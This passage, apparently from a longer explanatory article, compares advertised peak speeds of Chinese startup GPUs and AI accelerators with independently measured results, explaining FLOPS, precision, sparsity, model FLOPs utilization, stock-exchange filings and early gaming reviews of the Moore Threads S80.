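# Claimed and independently measured performance of Chinese startup GPUs

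## Peak figures, measured speed and the five companies

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images for computer games, and this parallel arithmetic later proved well suited to training and running AI models. The American company Nvidia dominates the market. Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren, Iluvatar CoreX and Enflame are five Chinese startups that sell GPUs or AI accelerators (chips for AI arithmetic that need not draw graphics) as alternatives to Nvidia's. They advertise these chips largely by peak speed, which is the most arithmetic a chip could do in a second if nothing held it up. Speed on real work is a different quantity that has to be measured.

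A GPU's peak figure and its measured speed can differ widely. Moore Threads rates its S80 gaming card at 14.4 trillion operations per second, above the 12.7 trillion of Nvidia's mid-range RTX 3060, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese-Made PCIe 5.0 Gaming GPU Benchmarks Emerge*. But when a graphics card collector known as Löschzwerg ran an early S80 through the graphics test Unigine Heaven, it scored 551 points, while Nvidia's 2012 GTX 680 scored 1,178. The GTX 680 result came from another enthusiast, so the comparison is loose, but differences in test conditions are unlikely to explain why such an old card scored about twice as high.

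### The five companies

Zhang Jianzhong, who had run Nvidia's business in China, founded Moore Threads in 2020. The company sells gaming cards and AI chips and trades in Shanghai. Dina (2026) reported in *Moore Threads plans a Hong Kong listing after its shares surged 420%* that it wants a second listing in Hong Kong.

Three former AMD engineers founded MetaX in September 2020. MetaX's C series competes with Nvidia's A100 and H100 data-centre chips, and its N series competes with the smaller T4, according to the financial column 侃见财经 (2026) in *“国产GPU第二股”，冲刺港股IPO*. MetaX shares have traded on Shanghai's STAR Market for technology companies since 17 December 2025, as 杨 (2026) noted in *国产 GPU 厂商沐曦股份筹划赴港上市*.

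Biren, founded in 2019, makes general-purpose GPUs for computation in data centres. Cao (2026) reported in *China's Biren seeks US$900m to fund GPU push and challenge Nvidia* that the company listed in Hong Kong on 2 January 2026 and by July was seeking another US$900 million, chiefly for its next generation of chips.

Iluvatar CoreX is the oldest of the five. Li Yunpeng, a former Oracle research director, founded it in 2015, according to Caproasia's *China AI GPU (Graphics Processing Unit) Startup Shanghai Iluvatar CoreX Semiconductor* (2026). It has two product lines, Tiangai for training and Zhikai for inference (running a trained model), and it listed on the Hong Kong exchange on 8 January 2026.

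Enflame, founded in 2018 and backed by the internet company Tencent, earned almost 87% of its 2025 income from AI accelerator cards and modules. Its shares began trading on the STAR Market on 11 September 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Enflame's Stock Almost Triples in Value as Tencent-Backed Chipmaker Debuts in Shanghai* (2026).

All five therefore went public within about a year, and some are raising money again. MetaX has filed confidentially for its own Hong Kong share sale, according to unnamed sources cited in *Chinese GPU start-up MetaX confidentially files for Hong Kong listing* (Chan, 2026). Investors as well as customers read these companies' performance figures, so the companies have a second reason to make the figures look good.

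### Where a peak figure comes from

Chipmakers state arithmetic speed in FLOPS, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point number is one that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation, as a string of digits and an exponent. One TFLOPS is a trillion such operations per second. Nobody has to run a program to arrive at the peak, because it follows from the design of the chip:

peak FLOPS = arithmetic units × 2 × clock speed

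The clock speed is the number of ticks per second that pace the chip's work. The factor of 2 is there because an arithmetic unit can multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total in a single tick, which the industry counts as two operations. This convention suits AI well enough, since most of the work in a neural network consists of long chains of this step.

Tom's Hardware lists the S80 with 4,096 arithmetic units and a clock of 1.8 GHz, or 1.8 billion ticks per second, which gives a peak of 4,096 × 2 × 1.8 billion, or about 14.7 TFLOPS. The usual advertised figure of 14.4 implies a clock nearer 1.76 GHz, so the difference is probably due to rounding. The GTX 680, which was twice as fast as the S80 in Unigine Heaven, has 1,536 units and a clock of about 1 GHz, so its peak is roughly 3.1 TFLOPS, about a fifth of the S80's.

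Some chips have matrix units, which are blocks of circuitry that carry out many multiply-and-add steps per tick. For these chips, the formula uses the number of those steps per tick instead of the number of arithmetic units. In either case, the chip reaches the calculated speed only if every unit has a multiplication and an addition to do on every tick, with its data already at hand. Real programs spend much of their time waiting for memory, other chips or software.

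Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a chip can read from or write to its own memory, is also a calculated maximum. The S80's memory has 256 data lines, each carrying 14 billion bits per second, for a total of 448 gigabytes per second at eight bits to the byte. This matches Nvidia's RTX 3060 Ti, a faster card than the 3060. The S80 therefore had enough arithmetic speed and bandwidth on paper, and Löschzwerg put much of the blame on its driver, the software through which programs use the card.

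### Precision, and dense and sparse peaks

A chip has a separate peak speed for each number format, or precision. FP32 uses 32 bits per number, FP16 and BF16 use 16, and FP8 uses 8. INT8 also uses 8 bits but holds only whole numbers, so vendors quote its speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS) rather than floating-point operations. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the peak, because multipliers for shorter numbers need less silicon and the same wiring carries twice as many numbers per clock cycle.

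FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits but divide them differently. BF16 covers the same range of magnitudes as FP32 with fewer significant digits, so very large or very small values are less likely to derail a training run. Developers commonly mix formats within one run. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the American company Reflection trained its Beam model with most of the arithmetic in BF16, reserving FP32 for numerically sensitive steps. Reflection used 8-bit and 4-bit formats to serve the finished model to users.

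A peak figure therefore means little without its precision. The S80's 14.4 TFLOPS is an FP32 figure, while the 240 TFLOPS peak of MetaX's main product, the C500, is in FP16, so their ratio is not the number of S80s that could replace a C500. A vendor that compares its own INT8 peak with a rival's BF16 peak gains a factor of about two from the choice of format alone.

Sparsity can add another factor of two to a peak figure. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can skip half the multiplications in a matrix if two out of every four neighbouring weights are zero. A sparse peak counts the skipped multiplications as though the chip had done them, so it is twice the dense peak, which counts only those performed. Few models have zeros in that pattern unless their developers put them there, so the dense peak is the relevant one for ordinary training.

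Even writers who follow the industry mix up sparse and dense peaks. 侃见财经 compared the MetaX C500's 240 TFLOPS with 1,979 for Nvidia's H100 and concluded that the H100 is about eight times as fast. But 1,979 is the H100's sparse peak. Its dense 16-bit peak is about 1,000 TFLOPS, the value that four Lenovo researchers use in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026). If MetaX's 240 is a dense figure, the H100's peak is a little over four times as high. The error here makes the Chinese chip look worse, but comparing its sparse peak with Nvidia's dense one would exaggerate its performance just as much.

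### Model FLOPs utilization

To connect a peak to finished work, engineers use model FLOPs utilization (MFU): the arithmetic that the model needs per second of training, as a share of the hardware's peak. For language models the usual approximation is

MFU = (6 × parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOPS per chip)

Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training, and tokens are the words and pieces of words that it processes. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Wani and colleagues, who take the formula from the research group Epoch AI, split the 6 into 2 for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction. Each parameter is multiplied by one incoming value and the product is added to a sum, which makes two operations. In the backward pass, the training software calculates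 how to correct the model. This takes four operations because every layer needs two calculations of the same size as the forward one. The first finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters, so that the software can adjust them. The second finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that the layer before can repeat the process. A model that is only answering prompts makes no backward pass, so the factor drops to 2.

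Training a model with 8 billion parameters takes 6 × 8 billion, or 48 billion, operations per token. An H100 that processes 7,900 tokens per second therefore does about 380 trillion useful operations per second (380 TFLOPS). Its dense peak is 1,000 TFLOPS, so its MFU is 38%.

Analysts also run the calculation in reverse, using an assumed MFU to estimate the hardware a job needs. Wani and colleagues do this for Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model trained on 36 trillion tokens. Training it takes about 1.73 × 10²⁴ operations, which would require about 1.26 million H100 hours at 38% MFU and about 2.29 million at 21%. An error in the assumed MFU therefore causes an error in the estimated number of chips.

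The *Beam Model Technical Report* is unusually open about the choices behind its MFU figure. Beam is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 23.4 billion out of 501.3 billion. The report counts only these active parameters. Counting all of them would have raised its MFU from 21% to an impossible 450%. The report also excludes recomputation, the practice of discarding intermediate results to save memory and calculating them again later, because it keeps the chips busy without training on more tokens. Finally, it divides by the dense BF16 peak. Dividing by the sparse peak would have halved the result.

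The team's count of useful work also left out the core of the attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones. This was about 2% of the arithmetic in Beam's main training phase. The share can grow with document length, so MFU figures for training on very long texts may understate the work the chips did.

### What Nvidia's chips reach

Nvidia's own chips fall far short of 100% MFU. Wani and colleagues cite 38 to 43% for Meta's training of Llama 3.1 on clusters of H100s. For the previous generation, which includes the A100, they use a working assumption of 25 to 35%. In November 2026, Reflection described training Beam on 6,144 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. The main training phase reached 21% when running steadily.

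| Run | Chip | Dense 16-bit peak (TFLOPS) | MFU | Useful TFLOPS per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | H100 | about 1,000 | 38–43% | 380–430 |
| Beam, pretraining, steady | B300 | 2,250 | 21% | about 470 |
| Beam, pretraining, average including warm-up after restarts | B300 | 2,250 | 18% | about 405 |
| Beam, later phase, 32,000-token context | B300 | 2,250 | 13.7% | about 310 |
| Beam, later phase, 512,000-token context | B300 | 2,250 | 7.7% | about 175 |

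The last column is the MFU multiplied by the peak, which gives the useful work each chip did per second. In steady pretraining, a B300 did more than an H100 did for Llama 3.1, at roughly half the MFU, because its peak is more than twice as high. MFU alone therefore doesn't show how fast a chip is, and a high MFU may partly reflect a modest peak, which some Chinese chips have and which makes a processor easier to keep busy. The two runs also had different workloads. The largest Llama 3.1 model uses all its parameters for every token, whereas an MoE model such as Beam has to send tokens back and forth between chips. A Chinese chip that trains an MoE model at 20% MFU is therefore doing about as well, relative to its peak, as the B300s did, and comparing it with Llama's 40% would make it look worse than it is.

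MFU also leaves out time when no training takes place. Over the 21.9 days of Beam's pretraining, 77% of wall-clock time went into steps the team kept, a share known as effective training time. The rest went to failures, restarts, lost progress and some days when Reflection used the cluster for other things. The share rose to 92.3% in the final fifth of the run, after the engineers relaunched it with a set of fixes. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives roughly 14% of peak for the whole run.

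An outsider can check that result from the headline numbers alone. Multiplying six operations by 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens, then dividing by the number of operations 6,144 chips could have performed at peak in 21.9 days, gives about 13%. The same calculation works for any training run whose owner discloses the active parameter count, token count, chip count and duration, including runs on Chinese hardware with no published MFU.

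### Who ran the test

Most figures for the five companies' chips come from people who stand to gain from them. The sources below are ordered from least to most independent.

1. *The vendor's own statement*, in a data sheet, a launch presentation or a prospectus. The vendor picks the workload, the software and the rival chip, and can leave out whatever went badly. Researchers at Cornell University made a related complaint about hardware vendors in general in Ding, Oh and colleagues (2026), *CCL-Bench 1.0*: they publish results for particular products on a limited set of measures.
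2. *A test that the vendor commissioned.* Someone else operates the equipment, but the vendor pays and may have a say in what appears.
3. *A vendor-run test open to audit.* Published rules fix the task and the accuracy that a chip must reach, and outsiders can inspect the submission. The vendor still decides which tasks to enter and tunes its software for them.
4. *A test by a partner or customer.* These testers run work that they need done, which makes an unrealistic workload less likely. They may still have a stake. Tencent is an investor in Enflame and has also taken about 30,000 of its second-generation chips, according to Chi (2026), in *China's four GPU chipmakers become public companies as Enflame Technology lists*, so a good result from Tencent would reflect well on its own money. The Llama and Beam figures belong at this level too, since Meta and Reflection were reporting on Nvidia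 hardware that they had chosen themselves.
5. *A test by an outsider who bought the chip.* Neither the money nor the results come from the vendor. Only this last group produces independent tests in the strict sense.

The order ranks sources by their motives, not their skill. Löschzwerg had no stake in the S80, but he ran one game benchmark with custom settings, and Tom's Hardware could not compare the score with its own results. Vendors' figures tend to be too high, but outsiders may lack the vendor's knowledge of how to get the best from an unfamiliar chip, which would make their figures too low. Ding and colleagues observe that public leaderboard wins often come from comparing a carefully tuned system with a rival on default settings, and that the ranking can change once both are tuned with equal care. On identical hardware, they found that the best configuration of one training framework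 could run up to three times slower than the best configuration of another. A difference that large could hide most of the fourfold gap in peak performance between a C500 and an H100, or make it look about twelvefold, so a result reported without the software used is weak evidence about the chip.

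## What the companies claim in data sheets, launches and stock-exchange filings

In February 2026 the Shanghai Stock Exchange, where Enflame had applied to list, asked the company how its chips compared with those of Chinese and foreign competitors. Enflame replied in April with *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市申请文件的审核问询函之回复报告*, which includes a table of the power draw, peak speed, memory and bandwidth of four Nvidia chips and two AMD chips. For its own S60 and L600 cards, Enflame gave no numbers in the table and wrote only that each is at a leading level among Chinese cards of its type.

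The other companies' disclosures are also patchy, and some of the available figures come from third parties. Moore Threads' annual report, *2025年年度报告* (2026), gives the main specifications of its current AI card, the S5000. EvoKernel's hardware database has figures, labelled as vendor claims, for the older S4000 (*摩尔线程 MTT S4000*) and for MetaX's main product, the C500 (*沐曦 曦云 C500*). The summary of MetaX's annual report printed in China Securities Journal (2026) describes the C500 and its successor, the C600, without giving figures. Huanqiu (2025) reported that the C600 can calculate in FP8, but gave no speed. For Biren, ServeTheHome's *MLPerf Inference v2.1 Results with Lots of New AI Hardware* mentions a 300-watt version of the BR104. MetaX's draft prospectus, *招股说明书* (2025), mentions Iluvatar's Tiangai series without specifications.

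The Nvidia rows below come from Enflame's table. Blank cells mark figures that these sources do not give.

| Chip | Peak (TFLOPS) and precision | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (W) | Nvidia chip in the vendor's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads S4000 | 100, BF16/FP16 | 48 | 0.77 | 450 | |
| Moore Threads S5000 | 1,000 dense, precision unstated | 80 | 1.6 | | H100, H20 and A100, by specification only |
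| MetaX C500 | 240, FP16 (侃见财经) or 128, BF16/FP16 (EvoKernel) | 64 | 1.8 | 350 | H200, for links between cards only |
| MetaX C600 | | | | | |
| Biren BR100 | | | | | A100 |
| Biren BR104 | | | | 300 | |
| Iluvatar Tiangai series | | | | | |
| Enflame S60 and L600 | | | | | |
| *Nvidia A100* | 312 dense, FP16 | 80 | 2.0 | 400 | |
| *Nvidia H20* | 148 dense, FP16 | 96 | 4.0 | 400 | |
| *Nvidia H100* | 989 dense, FP16 | 80 | 3.35 | 700 | |
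| *Nvidia H200* | 989 dense, FP16 | 141 | 4.8 | 700 | |

Bandwidth is the easiest specification to compare because it does not depend on the number format. Moore Threads' flagship, the S5000, has less bandwidth than Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020, and less than half that of the H100. The C500 has a tenth less than the A100.

Power also matters because a data centre has a limited supply. The S4000 draws more power than an A100 and has about a third of its peak throughput, so its peak is 0.22 TFLOPS per watt, compared with 0.78 for the A100. The C500's figure is 0.69 if its peak is 240 TFLOPS and 0.37 if it is 128.

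Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within American limits on exports to China, so it has less than half the A100's arithmetic speed but twice its memory bandwidth. A Chinese chip with a peak of 150 TFLOPS could therefore exceed the H20's peak arithmetic speed and still run far slower on work that depends on memory bandwidth. Any claim to outperform "Nvidia" needs to specify both the chip model and the task.

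### What "1,000 TFLOPS" means for the S5000

Moore Threads rates the S5000 at up to 1,000 TFLOPS of "AI (dense)" compute but does not give the precision, so the figure's closeness to the H100's 989 TFLOPS does not show that the two chips are equally fast.

The figure is probably for FP8, because the S5000 handles formats from FP8 up to 64 bits and vendors usually quote the peak for the shortest format a chip supports. Chen and Li (2025), two brokerage analysts who summarised the company's prospectus, also link the large rise in AI compute in its fourth chip generation, the one used in the S5000, to the addition of FP8. Peak throughput usually halves when the format's length doubles, so the card's 16-bit peak would be about 500 TFLOPS. The H100's peak is 989 TFLOPS at 16 bits and about 1,980 at FP8, so the S5000 would have roughly half the H100's peak in either format.

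The company's own performance claims also suggest a 16-bit peak closer to 500 TFLOPS than to 1,000. On its product page, *MTT S5000*, Moore Threads claims an MFU above 60% in training a Llama model and, in mainstream training tasks, over 74% of the performance of "leading international flagship products". With a peak of 1,000 TFLOPS, an MFU of 60% would give 600 useful TFLOPS, well above the 380 to 430 that Meta got from each H100 in training Llama 3.1, and Moore Threads would have had no reason to claim only 74%. With a peak of 500, it would give 300 useful TFLOPS, or 70 to 79% of Meta's results, and 74% is in the middle of that range. This calculation assumes that the 60% figure is accurate, that the rival was an H100 and that the company used the 16-bit peak to calculate MFU. Moore Threads doesn't state which rival or which peak it used.

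Moore Threads claims 10 exaFLOPS for its 10,000-card cluster, which is 10,000 times 1,000 TFLOPS, again without stating the precision. MetaX's prospectus quotes forecasts of China's AI computing capacity from the research firm IDC, which are in FP16. Adding the 10 exaFLOPS to an FP16 total would probably count the cluster at twice its FP16 capacity.

Moore Threads also markets the S5000 for a role that suits a card with high FP8 throughput and limited memory bandwidth. Its white paper *MTT S5000 Prefill as a Service 白皮书* proposes using the S5000 only for prefill, the stage in which the model reads the prompt and arithmetic throughput limits speed. Another GPU, which the company calls "A*", would handle decode, the stage in which the model writes its output and memory bandwidth limits speed.

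The headline result in that white paper is 95,920 prefill tokens per second, from a server with eight S5000s. The prompts were 64,000 tokens long, and the "prefix cache" hit rate was 90%. A prefix cache stores the results for text that earlier prompts began with, so the chips had to process only about a tenth of the input. If the total includes the cached tokens, the server computed about 9,600 tokens per second, or 1,200 per card. It probably does, because the total is nearly 12,000 per card and the product page claims only 4,000 or more. However, the two tests used different prompt lengths and probably different models.

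### Two figures for the MetaX C500

侃见财经 gives the C500's FP16 performance as 240 TFLOPS, almost twice the 128 TFLOPS in EvoKernel's database. EvoKernel cites only MetaX's home page for its figure and says the launch announcement contained "limited public detail".

Sparsity or a change of format would double the figure, but 240 is only 1.875 times 128, so neither explains the difference. More likely, 128 is someone's estimate. EvoKernel lists 64 compute units for the chip, which works out to exactly two TFLOPS per unit, and it marks its citation for the number of units as a community estimate.

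EvoKernel's one measurement of the C500 casts further doubt on its specifications. The database calculates the highest speed that a chip's peak and bandwidth would allow for a job, then divides the measured speed by it. For the C500 the result is 134%. No chip can run faster than its true limit, so either a specification is too low or the calculation is wrong. If arithmetic was the limit in that job, the chip was doing at least 172 TFLOPS. That is impossible if its peak is 128 TFLOPS, but it is about 71% of a peak of 240. If memory was the limit, the measurement is not evidence about the peak.

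Customer reports offer weaker support for the higher figure. Huanqiu reported that some customers found the C500 matched or beat foreign products of the same type. It named neither the customers nor the products, but a chip with 128 TFLOPS would have a lower 16-bit peak than any Nvidia chip in Enflame's table, even the H20. The better working figure is therefore 240 TFLOPS, although it also comes from a secondary source.

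The choice of peak affects every utilization figure for the chip. A C500 that does 100 TFLOPS of useful work runs at 42% utilization against a peak of 240 TFLOPS, or 78% against a peak of 128. An analyst who multiplied the 78% from one source by the 240 from another would get 187 useful TFLOPS, nearly double the real amount.

### Multiples without a baseline

Biren introduced the BR100 in 2022 and described its performance in multiples of the A100's. By then the A100 was two years old, and its replacement, the H100, was close. ServeTheHome reported that Nvidia entered the H100 in the same round of industry benchmarks that Biren entered. The H100's dense 16-bit peak is 3.2 times the A100's, so a chip three times as fast as the A100 would have been slightly slower than the H100.

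ServeTheHome presented the benchmark entry as Biren's BR100, but the card was a BR104. A reader commented that the BR104 has about half the performance of the BR100, and doubted that the larger chip was in production yet. If the reader was right, a customer who expected three times the performance of an A100 based on the launch would have got about one and a half times from the card then on trial.

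Moore Threads made a vaguer claim on 20 December 2025, when it announced Huagang, the successor to the chip architecture in the S5000. According to Li (2025), in *摩尔线程亮出全栈技术底牌*, the company promised 50% more compute density and up to ten times the *xiaoneng* (效能), which means something like effectiveness. In its annual report, the company dropped "up to" and reversed the two characters, claiming a tenfold gain in *nengxiao* (能效), which means energy efficiency.

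Neither version names the older chip, the number format or the task. If compute density means speed per unit of chip area, a Huagang chip of the same size would be 1.5 times as fast as its predecessor in the same format. To be ten times as efficient, it would have to draw only 15% of the power, which is hard to believe for a single generation. Huagang also adds FP4, a 4-bit format. If Moore Threads compared FP4 on the new chip with FP16 on an old one, the shorter format could make the new chip another four times as fast, or six times in total, and it would then have to draw 60% of the power. That is much easier to achieve, but most of the gain would come from the format, and a customer who trains in BF16 would not get that part.

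The company's other Huagang multiples have the same defect. It promises that a future graphics chip, Lushan, will render demanding games 15 times as fast, perform ray tracing 50 times as fast and run AI work 64 times as fast. The natural baseline would be one of its current gaming cards. If that is the S80, which lost to a 2012 Nvidia card in the test described earlier, large multiples are easier to reach because the starting point is low.

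On the S5000's product page, Moore Threads identifies its baselines only in footnotes, by specifications rather than names. The chips have 989, 148 and 312 TFLOPS of dense FP16 compute, and these figures and the bandwidths listed with them match the H100, the H20 and the A100. The main text calls all three "leading international flagship products", although the H100's peak is almost seven times the H20's. The S5000's claimed speed ranges from 64% of a flagship's in generating video to 8.1 times a flagship's in DSDP, a program that predicts how drug molecules attach to proteins. The DSDP result exceeds the S5000's advantage in AI arithmetic or memory bandwidth over any of the three chips. It must partly reflect other number formats or better-tuned software, so it is a poor guide to the card's speed at AI work.

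In its prospectus, MetaX compares itself with a named Nvidia chip only on the links between cards. It claims that its MetaXLink technology matches the interconnect bandwidth of the H200, which is listed as 900 gigabytes per second in Enflame's table. Fast links help when many cards train one model together. But the H100 has links of the same speed, so naming the H200 mainly associates MetaX with a more advanced product. The H200 differs from the H100 in having larger and faster memory, and MetaX's C500 has less than half the H200's memory capacity and speed.

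Enflame makes specialised AI accelerators, while Nvidia and most of the Chinese startups make general-purpose GPUs. In its reply to the exchange, Enflame argues that specialised designs do more work per watt than traditional GPUs, which compares them with a whole category of chip rather than a specific product. In the same reply, it concedes that its chips are less energy-efficient than the advanced ones that foreign leaders sell outside China, and blames the manufacturing and packaging available to it. Both statements can be true if the design's advantage is smaller than the manufacturing handicap. The concession is more useful to buyers because it covers the finished chips, which determine their electricity bills.

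### Why a filing is better evidence than a launch

A company chooses what to discuss at a launch, but in a listing review it has to answer the exchange's questions. Enflame had to answer 14 sets of them. When asked to quantify its share of the Chinese market, it replied that it had sold 66,000 cards and modules in 2025, about 1.7% of the roughly 4 million AI cards shipped in China that year, while Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million.

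The exchange also asked Enflame about a large 2022 write-down of its second-generation chips. Enflame corrected the date to 2023 and put the sum at 126 million yuan. It said the chips had lost value partly because their compute density, memory capacity and support for newer algorithms no longer suited the large language models that customers wanted to run.

Those responsible for stock-exchange filings can be held liable for false statements in them. CITIC Securities, the investment bank that sponsored Moore Threads' listing, undertakes in its *关于摩尔线程智能科技（北京）股份有限公司首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市之发行保荐书* (2025) to compensate investors for losses caused by false statements, misleading statements or major omissions in the documents it prepared. MetaX's directors and senior managers guarantee the accuracy of the company's half-year report, *2026年半年度报告* (2026), and accept individual and joint legal liability for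 it.

However, this process does not require anyone to benchmark a chip. Enflame's sponsor interviewed managers, sales staff and engineers, and visited Tencent to check records of where the cards were in use. Such checks can confirm that a customer has installed the cards, but they provide little evidence of speed. The review can also be quick. The exchange's listing committee approved Moore Threads' application 88 days after the exchange accepted it, according to *Sci-Tech Innovation Accelerates Again* (Niu, 2025).

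Liability also gives companies a reason to be vague. Customers could have tested a peak performance figure for the L600 if Enflame had published one, but "leading in China" is almost impossible to disprove. Moore Threads states in its annual report that it left out information that could harm its business if disclosed, as the regulations on commercial secrets allow. MetaX warns in its half-year report that descriptions of future plans are not commitments to investors, so a promise about an unreleased chip is not much firmer in a filing than at a launch.

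American export controls may be another reason for missing figures. MetaX says in its prospectus that Washington based its 2022 limits on a chip's peak performance and the bandwidth of its links, and in 2025 required foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies, to check their customers more closely. Advertising a high peak could make it harder for a startup to find a foreign foundry willing to produce its chip.

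Even basic figures in company filings can disagree. MetaX wrote in June 2025 that CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, had more than 6 million developers, while Enflame gave a figure of more than 4 million in April 2026. Neither company has much to gain from getting this wrong, and they most likely copied from different sources. Their statements about their own sales and write-downs are more reliable because accountants and sponsors can inspect the underlying records.

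### What the companies concede about Nvidia

The filings contain several admissions against the companies' own interests, which deserve more trust than their boasts. Moore Threads acknowledged in its prospectus that its products' performance still has to improve to catch up with Nvidia and AMD, according to Webull's *Moore Thread Science and Technology Innovation Board IPO “Inquired*. It said Nvidia had clear advantages in performance, compatibility and building large GPU clusters. It also described the S80's FP32 speed as "close to" that of Nvidia's RTX 3060, although the S80's advertised peak is higher. But in the same document, Moore Threads claimed that its S5000 cluster was more efficient than comparable foreign ones.

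Enflame concedes that Nvidia is ahead in software and in the range of customers and uses its products reach. Nvidia can also supply a complete system of processors, AI chips, links and networking, while Enflame depends on major customers for the network and for help with deployment. Enflame's admission about single chips compares them only with products that foreign companies sell outside China. This excludes the H20, the Nvidia chip whose peak performance a Chinese competitor could most easily match.

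Enflame also acknowledges that foreign chips still dominate the pretraining of models with a trillion or more parameters, because Chinese cards lag in computing power, interconnects, cluster stability and software. It says its own fourth-generation hardware has been used to pretrain several models from Alibaba's Qwen family and small to medium-sized versions of Tencent's Hunyuan. The company sells most of its cards for inference, which it says is less demanding.

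In the reply, Enflame says the main customers of the other four startups, Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren and Iluvatar, are outside the internet industry, and argues that internet companies set the hardest technical requirements. These claims favor Enflame, which competes with the four and whose largest customer is Tencent. But if Enflame is right about the customers, the four had made few large sales by the end of 2025 to the buyers best equipped to test a chip thoroughly.

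MetaX makes the broadest admission, which covers the whole Chinese industry. It writes in its prospectus that domestic GPUs have been closing the gap with foreign leaders in theoretical compute and bandwidth, but that software often limits them in practice, so measured results and stability differ considerably from theoretical performance. It does not apply this to its own chips. It lists its own weaknesses as small scale, limited funding and a shortage of senior engineers, and maintains that its products have reached the level of mainstream high-end foreign processors. To support this, it cites tests by several national laboratories, computing centres and research institutes, but its summary does not name the testers or the rival chips.

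## Independent gaming reviews of the Moore Threads S80

Of the five startups' GPUs, only Moore Threads' S80 and its smaller variants were sold to consumers, so outsiders could buy one, take it apart and publish their findings. Getting an S80 still took some effort. Moore Threads distributed the first cards by lottery and did not answer repeated requests from the YouTube channel Linus Tech Tips, according to Appuals' *China's MTT S80 Unboxed & Reviewed by Linus Tech Tips*. Воробьев (2026) writes in *Обновленный обзор китайских видеоускорителей Moore Threads MTT S80 и S70* that the Russian site iXBT went through Chinese suppliers in 2023 and had to buy a complete PC to get the card.

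Reviewers who bought their own cards had no stake in the result. The first Chinese reviews, from November 2022, may have been less independent. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, noticed that several outlets had run the same tests in nearly the same order and speculated that the outlets were following a guide from the vendor.

### What a graphics driver does

A game calls functions in a standard graphics library, usually Microsoft's DirectX, and the GPU's driver turns each call into instructions for that particular chip. DirectX versions 9, 11 and 12 date from 2002, 2009 and 2015. Some games use Vulkan or OpenGL instead.

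Part of the driver's job is to translate calls, such as one to draw a set of triangles with a certain texture, into commands in the chip's own format. The PC's main processor does this translation, so a slow driver can leave the GPU waiting for commands.

The driver also compiles shaders, the small programs that calculate the position of every corner and the colour of every pixel. Games supply shaders in a general form, and the driver converts them to the chip's machine code. A poor compiler can produce code that draws the right picture but runs slowly because it takes too many steps or often waits for memory.

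Finally, the driver schedules the work by controlling which data stays in the card's memory, the order in which jobs enter the chip, and when one job must wait for another to finish. Unnecessary waits leave arithmetic units idle, but a job that starts too early corrupts the picture.

A modern game can contain thousands of shaders, and each version of DirectX has its own functions and rules. Nvidia has had decades to find and fix the resulting driver bugs. HotHardware's *China's Moore Threads S80 GPU Battles A GeForce RTX 3060* notes that even Intel was struggling with its graphics drivers at the time, and calls it impressive that a two-year-old company had a working Windows driver at all.

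### EXPreview, November 2022

The Chinese site EXPreview paid 2,999 yuan (about $420) for an S80 bundled with an Asus motherboard. It tested the card against an RTX 3060 on a PC with an Intel Core i7-12700K processor, 16 GB of memory and Windows 10, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-Made Moore Thread GPU Can't Match RTX 3060*. The RTX 3060 was about 2.5 times as fast in 3DMark06, a 2006 test that EXPreview used because the S80 could not run newer ones properly. In Unigine Valley, a landscape scene from 2013, the RTX 3060 was 2 to 7.6 times as fast. The gap was widest at 4K under DirectX 9, where the S80 averaged 26.1 frames per second and the RTX 3060 averaged 197.9.

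EXPreview also ran more than a dozen games, mostly old or Chinese ones, but published no RTX 3060 results for them. The S80 reached 149 fps in League of Legends at 1080p and 182 fps in the shooter CrossFire, both playable speeds in undemanding games. The most recent title was a Final Fantasy XIV benchmark, which the S80 ran at 43 fps at 4K. HotHardware found that score to be about a third of its own result for Intel's Arc A770, which the RTX 3060 comfortably beats in this benchmark.

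### BullsLab, early 2023

The South Korean YouTube channel BullsLab compared the S80, which has 4,096 arithmetic units, with Nvidia's GT 1030, an entry-level card with 384. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moore Threads MTT S80 GPU Lags Behind GT 1030* reports that only DirectX 9 games worked on the S80, although Moore Threads advertised DirectX 11 support.

The S80 was often about half as fast as the GT 1030. At 1080p, Club386 lists 38 fps for the S80 against 86 for the GT 1030 in StarCraft II, 35 against 77 in Skyrim, and 108 against 260 in League of Legends. Assassin's Creed Brotherhood was unplayable on the S80 at 10 fps, while the GT 1030 ran it at 101. The S80 was faster in three of the ten games, Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, Lost Ark and Tree of Savior, so weak hardware alone does not explain its poor results in the others.

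BullsLab also tested Nvidia's 2016 GTX 1060 and found it far ahead of the S80. In November 2022, unwire.hk (2022) had reported that the two cards were level in Chinese media tests. The results probably differ because the early Chinese reviews relied heavily on games that the S80 could run well.

### PC Watch, 2023

By the time the Japanese site PC Watch tested the S80 later in 2023, the driver could run some DirectX 11 games, but DirectX 12 still did not work. TechPowerUp reported that the reviewers encountered frequent freezes and error messages under DirectX 11. They sometimes switched to DirectX 9 to get stable results.

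PC Watch compared the S80 with the GTX 1050 Ti, a 2016 budget card with a peak of 2.1 TFLOPS and a quarter of the S80's memory bandwidth. The frame rates below come from TweakTown's *Moore Threads MTT S80 benchmarked, less than GeForce GTX 1050 Ti performance*. Dividing them by each card's FP32 peak, which is 14.4 TFLOPS for the S80, gives frames per second per advertised TFLOPS.

| Game | DirectX | S80 (fps) | GTX 1050 Ti (fps) | S80 (fps per TFLOPS) | GTX 1050 Ti (fps per TFLOPS) |
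|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Six Siege | 11 | 35.0 | 165.5 | 2.4 | 79 |
| Apex Legends | 11 | 29.9 | 108.9 | 2.1 | 52 |
| Final Fantasy XIV | 11 | 32.8 | 55.5 | 2.3 | 26 |
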